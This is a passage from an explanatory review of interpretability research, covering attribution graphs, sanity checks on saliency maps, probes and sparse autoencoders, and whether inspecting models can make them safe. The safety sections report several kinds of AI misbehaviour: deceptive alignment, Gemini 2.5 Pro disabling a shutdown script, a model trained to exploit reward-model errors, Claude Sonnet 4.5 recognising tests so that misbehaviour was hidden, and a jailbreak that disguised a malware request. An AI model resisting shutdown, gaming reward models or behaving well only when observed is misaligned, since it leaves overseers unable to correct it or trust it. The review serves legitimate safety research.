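If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a feature that promotes "Austin" has a weight of 0.4, it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows all these contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens to the output. The graph can have millions of connections, so researchers remove the least influential parts and group similar features by hand.

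### How Claude gets from Dallas to Austin

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", but it could have memorised this as a single association. In the graph, the answer instead depends on an intermediate step, Texas:

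1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital.
3. These and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin".

There is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently uses a shortcut alongside the route through Texas.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a version of the prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Geiger's group used the same kind of swap to test hypotheses about BERT. The result is good evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas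 to Austin would not produce Sacramento.

A more surprising result was that the model seemed to choose rhymes before writing the line that contained them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the team had expected the model to choose the rhyme on reaching the last word. When the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 other poems, the next line ended with the injected word 70% of the time, usually after a new and reasonably natural lead-up. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder lacks the right features.

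Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and the cases they published are successes. They write that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

### Where the graphs fail

Holding the attention weights fixed hides how the model decides where to attend. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows that "Sally" follows because it occurred earlier, but not why the model attended to that word, which the work on induction heads had explained in 2021. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. Error nodes also hide computation. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, the model refused,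 but they couldn't trace the refusal to its source because nearly everything on the scrambled words was error.

A graph can also look complete but misrepresent the model's procedure. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy network that computes logical functions in several known steps. The transcoder reproduced the outputs but replaced the chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The sparsity penalty can favor such shortcuts because it is lower when fewer features are active. If one layer detects Dallas and a later one derives Texas from it, a single cross-layer feature for Dallas could write both outputs, so one feature would be active instead of two. The study was a one-week project, and its evidence from real language models is preliminary. It is still a reason to distrust any step, or missing step, that nobody has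 tested on the original model.

Addition raises a related doubt. For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that estimates the sum as roughly 92 and another that finds its last digit, 5. Some features act like entries in a table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9". But Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found in 2025 that other language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, much like the small network that learned modular addition. In a report later that year, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organisations acknowledged that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into separate features. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 36 and 59 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

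### Replications in open models

According to the joint report, several independent versions of the method found many of the same mechanisms in open models. In Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Claude, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas again activated features for Texas before those for Austin, though the model also used shortcuts in parallel. Free software now lets anyone make such graphs, and by the time of the report, users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* has since extended the method to models of proteins.

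Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies a transcoder to a task whose mechanism researchers had already worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 11, and earlier work had identified neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt. The paper reports that the transcoder found relevant features without guidance, but they split the task differently from those neurons. One feature promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another was active only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. The known neurons compare two numbers, while these features look more like a collection of rules of thumb, possibly because sparse training rewards features that are rarely active.

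Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the rhyme experiment on Claude, because the model and its transcoder are private. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) therefore used a much simpler method to look for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and, separately, lines that rhyme with "sick", then added the difference between the two averages to the activations at the end of a new first line. Except in some of the smallest models, the second line then usually ended in the new rhyme, about as often as the model rhymed correctly without interference.

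To check that the words in between had changed too, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word, and had each model complete what was left. Every model still chose a word with the planned rhyme more often than chance. This confirms the claim from the attribution graphs that models plan rhymes in advance, and extends it to models with only a billion weights. The test didn't require a transcoder, although the graph had indicated where in the text to look.

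### Splitting the weights instead

SAEs and transcoders both describe a model through a second network, which is why they have reconstruction errors and may compute things differently. Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced it in January 2025. It writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

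Parameter decomposition tries to find the pieces that training put into a network's weights. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any one input. If one piece turned "Texas" into "Austin" and another turned "California" into "Sacramento", removing the California piece should not change the model's answer when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. ROME, the method for editing facts, adds the simplest kind of piece, a rank-one matrix, to a weight matrix.

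The original method needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for large models. In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, by then at Goodfire, published a version that needs less compute, called stochastic parameter decomposition. It estimates how much each piece matters for each input, then removes random amounts of the pieces that supposedly don't matter. If the output changes, the estimate was wrong, and training corrects it. The method therefore tests whether a piece matters by intervening on the model itself, while an SAE learns only to rebuild activations.

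Both 2025 papers mainly used small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, so they could check the pieces against those mechanisms. Goodfire has since applied the approach to a transformer, with the results that Linsefors cited about MLP neurons. But researchers don't have known mechanisms to check against in a language model, so they still have to describe each piece and test the description, as they do with features.

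## Do the findings survive controls and simple baselines?

A clear feature description, a convincing heat map or an accurate probe may reflect the method more than the network. Researchers check this by applying the method to a network that has learned nothing relevant, to see whether the results look much the same, or by comparing the method with something simpler on the same task. For instance, ordinary photographs helped people predict a neuron's activity better than feature visualizations did. Saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all looked less promising after such tests.

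### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and drew a new saliency map at each stage. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what the original network learned should look different in both cases.

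The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the plain gradient, produces sharper maps by setting negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any network.

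With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible even when several blocks of layers had random weights, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. Each pixel's score scales with its difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels score zero in any network. A white digit on a black background therefore shows up in the scores even if the network can't recognize digits.

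Yona and Greenfeld replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of pictures may have caused some of the failures. If a picture contains only a digit, a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, but a map of a random network may also do so. They added shapes to the pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and gave a different map for a random network.

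Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a common measure of similarity between maps gives its best result for pure noise, since two noisy maps never resemble each other. Gradients are noisy, which partly explains why they passed the randomization checks.

Randomizing the weights in the later layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. Suppose the earlier layers produce two groups with the same number of activations, one group at least five times as strong as the other. When the strong group adds to a later neuron's total, the weak group adds more in at most about 6% of random draws, so the same parts of the picture continue to dominate. When Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring parts of photographs, they found that guided backpropagation was better than the plain gradient at identifying the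 parts that affected the network's output.

Both replies weaken the case against guided backpropagation, but neither disputes that an explanation must depend on the network. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test to pass or fail methods, not to rank them. Adebayo's broader warning that a map can look right and still reveal little about the network holds up well.

### Probes that memorise their labels

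A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A language model has no reason to represent such labels. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

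selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes individual words easier to recognise.

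Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels drops substantially when the language model itself has random weights, so this accuracy doesn't depend on the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations. These criticisms concern how to measure the problem and don't make a large probe's accuracy any more informative.

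### SAE features from networks that learned nothing

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well automated descriptions predict where its features are active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to the Pythia models, which are open and have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. It compared SAEs trained on the original models with SAEs trained on copies with random weights, scoring 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the two versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when every token got a new random embedding each time it occurred.

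A likely reason is that the same word still produces similar activations in a random network, so an SAE can find features for single words, which are easy to describe. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while most of those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. The SAEs had therefore found something that came from training, but the usual score did not reflect it.

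Earlier controls had been more favourable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the learned features consistently beat the baselines, even on randomly chosen text. Bricken and colleagues had also found that description scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues saw a gap in their smaller models too, but it was narrower in larger ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests also checking whether the same features appear when SAEs are retrained from different starting values. SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 can score well, but their features don't reappear after retraining.

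Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact but made part of the SAE random. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, versus 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 versus 0.72 for classifying text with a single feature, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others.

These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because the baseline that came closest to matching them on interpretability and editing could still learn a lot. Its feature directions only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. A direction of length 1 could therefore have a learned component of up to 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is large compared with the cosine between two random directions in this model,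 which is typically only about 0.02.

When the directions were completely fixed, the share of variation that one type of SAE reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and another type's editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Classification performance hardly changed. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, at least one will probably correlate with any given concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data is harder to dismiss because they knew which features the SAEs should recover. They built activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

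Some standard SAE scores are clearly faulty. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found two that can get worse as an SAE trains, so they can favor an untrained SAE over a trained one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) presents a better score for image models, which drops to near zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations.

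### Prompts and averages against SAEs

SAEs could be useful even if nobody can confirm that their features are the right ones. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how useful they are on the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2. It took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features and used a language model to write 144 training examples for each.

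One task was to detect the concept in new text. The other was to steer the model so that it brought the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency, and the overall score was

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives a score of zero. Difference in means, which Maar and colleagues later used for rhymes, was among the simplest methods. Here it compares examples with and without the concept to find a direction that can both detect the concept and steer the model.

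| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The SAE scored poorly on detection largely because of the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a feature, detection improved greatly, though only to about the level of counting words. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

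In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suggest that the comparison with prompting may be unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable if one wants to know whether a feature represents a concept, but it doesn't help a developer who just needs the behaviour.

Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE features to the tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. The SAEs then came close to LoRA but still trailed prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches in each run, while AxBench tested 500 concepts fixed in advance. The result shows that SAEs contain some good features for steering, but a developer may not find the one they need.

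In February 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested detection more broadly, on 113 classification datasets. They examined whether adding probes built on SAE features to a set of ordinary classifiers, such as logistic regression, improved performance. They also tried conditions in which they thought SAEs might help: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them brought no consistent improvement. SAEs did help reveal faulty datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results.

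Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the SAEs used in AxBench, reported its own negative results that March. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that were not in the training examples. The team had hoped that a few meaningful features would work better on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on all the activations:

- An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
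- A single SAE feature could not even fit the training examples.
- About 20 features together fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.
- Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information. The team decided to put less effort into SAE research and changed its wider strategy that December. It kept SAEs as one tool among others, partly because they had been fairly helpful for finding problems in datasets.

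Learning the features may not be necessary. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a set of features without training, from the weights that turn a model's final activations into token scores. In classification tests, these features achieved 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's gain in accuracy over chance.

### Looking for what nobody has labelled

Difference in means and linear probes need examples of a concept, so someone has to think of the concept first. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs don't have this limitation, and they took their list of 500 concepts from SAEs. A benchmark that supplies the concepts in advance doesn't test how well SAEs find them, which is the job SAEs are best suited for.

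In 2025, Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues used SAEs for this purpose. They trained an SAE on embeddings of whole texts, picked the features that best predicted an outcome, such as which headlines attracted more readers, and had a language model describe these features. On real datasets, their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods they compared it with. It also used a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of recent methods based on language models.

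This success doesn't show that SAE features are the units of a network. The findings were about headlines, and anyone could check them on new headlines without trusting the SAE. A suggested mechanism inside a model is harder to verify, because it still has to be tested with an intervention like the one that confirmed the "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin.

Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench and later a critic of Cammarata's essay, has also defended interpretability as a whole. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he notes that people once dismissed neural networks as a dead end. This is a weak argument, since people have also dismissed many ideas that really were dead ends. His examples of practical benefits are more persuasive. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used their visualisations of an image network to design a better one in 2013, and the discovery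 of induction heads later helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer.

But he doesn't discuss SAEs, and concedes that he cannot yet point to a success story in AI safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without mechanistic analysis.

### Ordinary correction, but late

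This history looks more like ordinary scientific correction than repeated failure. Many of the critics had helped build the methods they tested. Hewitt had introduced the structural probe, and two of Kantamneni's co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had worked on improving SAEs. The claims became narrower, but most of the methods remained useful. Linear probes, for example, were the baseline that beat SAEs in 2025, although researchers had learned in 2019 to treat probe results with caution.

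The delay in running these controls is harder to excuse, because they took far fewer resources than the work whose interpretation they changed. Adebayo's test came five years after Simonyan's saliency maps. By 2023, SAE researchers knew that a method should give different results for a random network, and Bricken and colleagues had tested this on a one-layer model. Yet Heap's study of larger models appeared eight months after Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million features on Claude.

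| Method | Hope | Test | Result | Remaining use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Show what a decision depended on | Randomise the network's weights | Some popular maps hardly changed | Spotting gross errors, then checking them on altered inputs |
| Probes | Show what a layer represents | Give words random labels | Large probes memorised most of them | Small probes as cheap monitors |
| SAE feature descriptions | List the concepts a model has learned | Randomise the model or part of the SAE | Scores often stayed nearly as high | Suggesting hypotheses to test by intervention |
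| SAE-based detection | Recognise concepts more reliably | Compare with linear probes | No consistent gain, and worse on unfamiliar harmful prompts | Exploring datasets for patterns nobody has labelled |
| SAE-based steering | Control a model precisely | Compare with prompting and retraining | Prompting worked better | Testing what a feature does |

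## Can looking inside a model make it safe?

Many of the researchers who trained sparse autoencoders and traced circuits wanted a way to check an AI system that might be hiding something, rather than a way to explain decisions about loans or photographs. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described how such a system could arise through what they called deceptive alignment. During training, a model might acquire a goal its developers didn't intend, infer that they would correct it if they noticed, and behave well until they stopped watching.

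A test of behaviour can't expose a model that does this perfectly. Suppose one in ten models trained in a certain way is deceptive, and that a deceptive model behaves well whenever it might be under test. Every model then passes, so a pass leaves the probability of deception at 10%, and a hundred more tests leave it there too. Now suppose that a scan of the activations flags 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. The probability that an unflagged model is deceptive is

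(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

The scan is useful although it misses a fifth of the deceptive models, because it measures something they haven't adjusted to suit the examiner.

The argument is weaker if the model is a less skilful deceiver, because it would sometimes fail to recognise a test. Amodei accepts that questioning a model can reveal something, and objects only that the method is unreliable. A bigger problem is that the scan's error rates are based on invented figures of 80% and 5%, and nobody can measure the real ones without a supply of models already known to be deceptive.

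### Olah's reasons in 2019

In November 2019, Hubinger published a summary of Olah's views. Olah hoped that developers would use interpretability to audit a finished model before releasing it. He also thought that developers would design better models if they could see what their training had produced, and that they might give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself. Another of his ideas was "microscope AI", which meant training a model to predict something, never letting it act, and looking inside it to find out what it had learned about the world.

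Training a model on feedback about its reasoning has a serious drawback. If developers train the model until their tools no longer find bad reasoning, it may have stopped reasoning badly, or it may have learned to reason badly in ways the tools can't detect. Researchers still disagree about this problem.

Hubinger also recorded Olah's prediction that models would become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because they would form cleaner concepts, and then harder again as their concepts went beyond human ones. The evidence since then is mixed. In tests with people, newer vision models were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1, but Cammarata made the last layer of InceptionV1 much more readable with ordinary improvements to its design.

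### The case for complete understanding

Amodei's April 2025 essay was the most prominent statement of the ambitious hope. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would very probably detect a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. Developers would use it as doctors use scans, to diagnose a problem, treat it and scan again. He said he would bet strongly on reaching this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

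Amodei was less confident that this would happen soon enough, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. He supported restricting chip exports to China partly because he thought a lead of a year or two would give interpretability time to catch up. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the list covered perhaps 3% of them.

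Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, made a more technical case that December in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program with print statements, each of which reveals a little and can mislead. A debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. He thinks interpretability could do the same for questions such as whether a model is scheming, where different explanations predict the same behaviour.

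His other reason is that future systems will probably differ from current ones. A fix that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning in the next model. Someone who knows why it works has a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

Gao also argues that ambitious research can measure its progress, contrary to a common complaint. One test is to describe what activates each feature, replace the real activations with those predicted from the description, and see whether the model still works. Another is to apply causal scrubbing to a proposed circuit. He admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of such tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He regards this as room for improvement, though it also shows how far the field is from its goal.

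As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's circuits with the circuit in GPT-2 small that picks the indirect object. That circuit's 26 attention heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. His team's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his team trained its models to be readable. He hopes to build a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use what he learns from it to build an interpretable GPT-2.

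Later work on neurons adds a new argument for this view. If a network's neurons are mostly legible, as Cammarata believes, researchers can experiment on them directly, and AI agents can do most of the experiments. This would partly answer the old objection that studying ten curve detectors took months of human work. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Describing what a neuron contributes would then not require a new dictionary for every layer.

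A critic replying to Gao's essay asks what "full understanding" could mean. No person can hold all the details of a large model in mind. Answering even one question correctly requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer, which self-repair makes hard in practice. If the aim is only to give better-supported answers than other methods, the critic sees little reason to call it ambitious. The objection to the slogan is fair, but Gao's replacement test is well defined even if no one can hold the whole model in mind.

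### Networks with a few hundred weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI safety mathematically, offered the ambitious researchers much smaller networks to study. Its AlgZoo collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

For that task, the network reads one number at a time and keeps a running summary of d numbers. It needs d weights to read the input, d² to update the summary, and another n × d to score the possible positions in a list of n numbers. A network with d = 4 and n = 3 has 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 weights, and one with d = 16 and n = 10 has 16 + 256 + 160 = 432. ARC's researchers thought they more or less understood the 32-weight network, but had failed to understand the 432-weight one despite substantial effort.

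One demanding standard is that a full explanation of a network should let someone estimate how often it is right by reasoning from its weights, without running it on many examples. Most of the circuit explanations in this report would fail this test because they cover only what a network does on typical inputs.

Larger networks aren't always harder to understand. The network that learned modular addition was far larger than any of ARC's in AlgZoo, but its weights had a regular trigonometric structure that people already knew how to describe. A small network can combine approximations that have no neat summary. Language models probably contain both kinds of computation. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) suggests that the field has succeeded where structure is prominent and legible, but has made little progress on a long tail of messy rules of thumb. AlgZoo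 is good evidence that researchers can fail to understand this second kind of computation even in a network whose weights fit on one page.

### Settling for partial understanding

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. The tools make errors, and failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He didn't expect behavioural tests to be reliable enough for very capable systems either, and recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

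A second layer adds more when it fails on different models from the first. If a behavioural test misses 30% of deceptive models and a scan misses 20%, and their mistakes are independent, only 6% get past both. If every model that fools the scan also fools the test, 20% get past both. The pragmatic case therefore depends less on how accurate a tool is than on whether it makes different mistakes from the others.

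That December, his team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It advised researchers to start with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then choose a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem in a current model. They should try the simplest methods first, including ones that never look inside the model. The team had concluded from a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders that better reconstruction scores didn't mean a method was useful.

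Google DeepMind describes a case in which the simplest method was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it was told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Although this looked like self-preservation, the researchers read the model's written reasoning and found signs that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or permitting the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied.

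The changed prompt makes this explanation convincing, since a model's own account of its reasons may not be true. The explanation may not apply to other models. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

### The case against the mechanistic approach

In August 2023, the French AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie examined the usual reasons for expecting interpretability to reduce the risks of AI and rejected almost all of them. He thought too many AI safety researchers were working on interpretability. He also argued that deception need not be located in any one part of a model. A model could deceive someone by combining harmless features, such as one for predicting what people believe and one for choosing effective words, so a complete list of its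 features would contain nothing alarming.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued more broadly in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large neural networks are probably complex systems like the weather or the mind, in which the important patterns appear only at a higher level. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up neurons.

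They also argue from compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can use might fill a paragraph. If the paragraph captured the model's behaviour, the model could have been far smaller. Any explanation shorter than the model must leave something out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where accidents are most likely.

The compression argument is a strong one against summarising a whole model, but an auditor rarely needs to do that. Much of a language model's size goes into storing facts about the world, and an auditor can learn whether the model is lying about a failed test without understanding what it knows about geography. This does depend on whether the mechanism behind the lie is compact, which the compression argument can't settle.

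Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's track record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. They found a group of components that seemed responsible, but these worked less well after a slight change in the question format. That finding was fragile, but the claim that none of the field's results has stood the test of time is too strong. Induction heads have held up as a mechanism, and linear probes now monitor models in commercial use.

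Their alternative is representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers find directions that represent high-level properties such as honesty, then read or change them without working out how the neurons produce them. In practice this is close to the probing and steering that DeepMind's team recommends. The sceptics and the pragmatists disagree more about what the field has achieved than about which tools to use next.

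### Finding a goal that someone has hidden

To test whether an audit works, researchers need a model whose hidden aim they already know. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment with such a model. They first trained it on invented documents about the errors of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One document claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these errors. It also began to exploit errors it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

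Four teams who knew nothing of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed; it could only talk to the model.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from looking inside the model. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which included the documents that had given the model its aim. Google DeepMind points out that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search for these documents. A model that developed a bad goal by accident would have no such documents. The teams also knew there was something to find, so the game didn't measure how often an auditor would report a bad goal in a model that had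 none.

A later method removes the first of these advantages. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. On an automated auditing test, AI agents using this tool did better than agents using other methods, and could find the problem without the training data.

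Reading sentences is much easier than interpreting a list of features. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description could be partly false and still help the second copy rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

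### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspicion

Models' ability to recognise tests became a practical problem in 2025. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests, so the result was hard to interpret.

A team led by Jack Lindsey took a pair of contrasting prompts and computed the difference v between the model's activations on them, which gave a direction for awareness of being tested. They then subtracted a multiple of v from the activations h during the tests:

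h′ = h − αv

With its awareness of being tested partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases. This became the leading example, for Nanda's team, of useful work without deep understanding. Nobody knew in detail how the model recognised tests, and a direction from a single pair of prompts had worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders. In a talk the day after the team's announcement, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called this work one of the cases that had influenced his thinking.

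However, v may contain more than awareness of being tested. Suppose the stream has two numbers, one for suspicion of a test and one for caution, with values (2, 1). If v is (1, 0), subtracting it twice gives (0, 1), which removes the suspicion and leaves the caution. But if the two prompts also differed in tone and v is (1, 0.5), the result is (0, 0). The model then misbehaves because it has lost its caution, though it might never have misbehaved in real use.

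Google DeepMind raises this possibility itself and doubts that it explains the result. One way to check would be to subtract the same direction on tasks where the model suspects nothing. If bad behaviour increased, that would suggest the steering had caused it. In the example, a cautious model with activations (0, 1) stays cautious if v is (1, 0) but not if v is (1, 0.5).

Choosing the direction carries a related danger. Lindsey's team found several directions that completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it attempt blackmail in a test scenario. If researchers tried many directions and kept the one that produced the most misbehaviour, they would favour directions that happen to contain some misbehaviour themselves. Lindsey warned against optimising for this result for much the same reason. The 8% is therefore good evidence that the original 0% was not trustworthy,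 but much weaker evidence of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave when it thought nobody was testing it.

### The Jacobian lens

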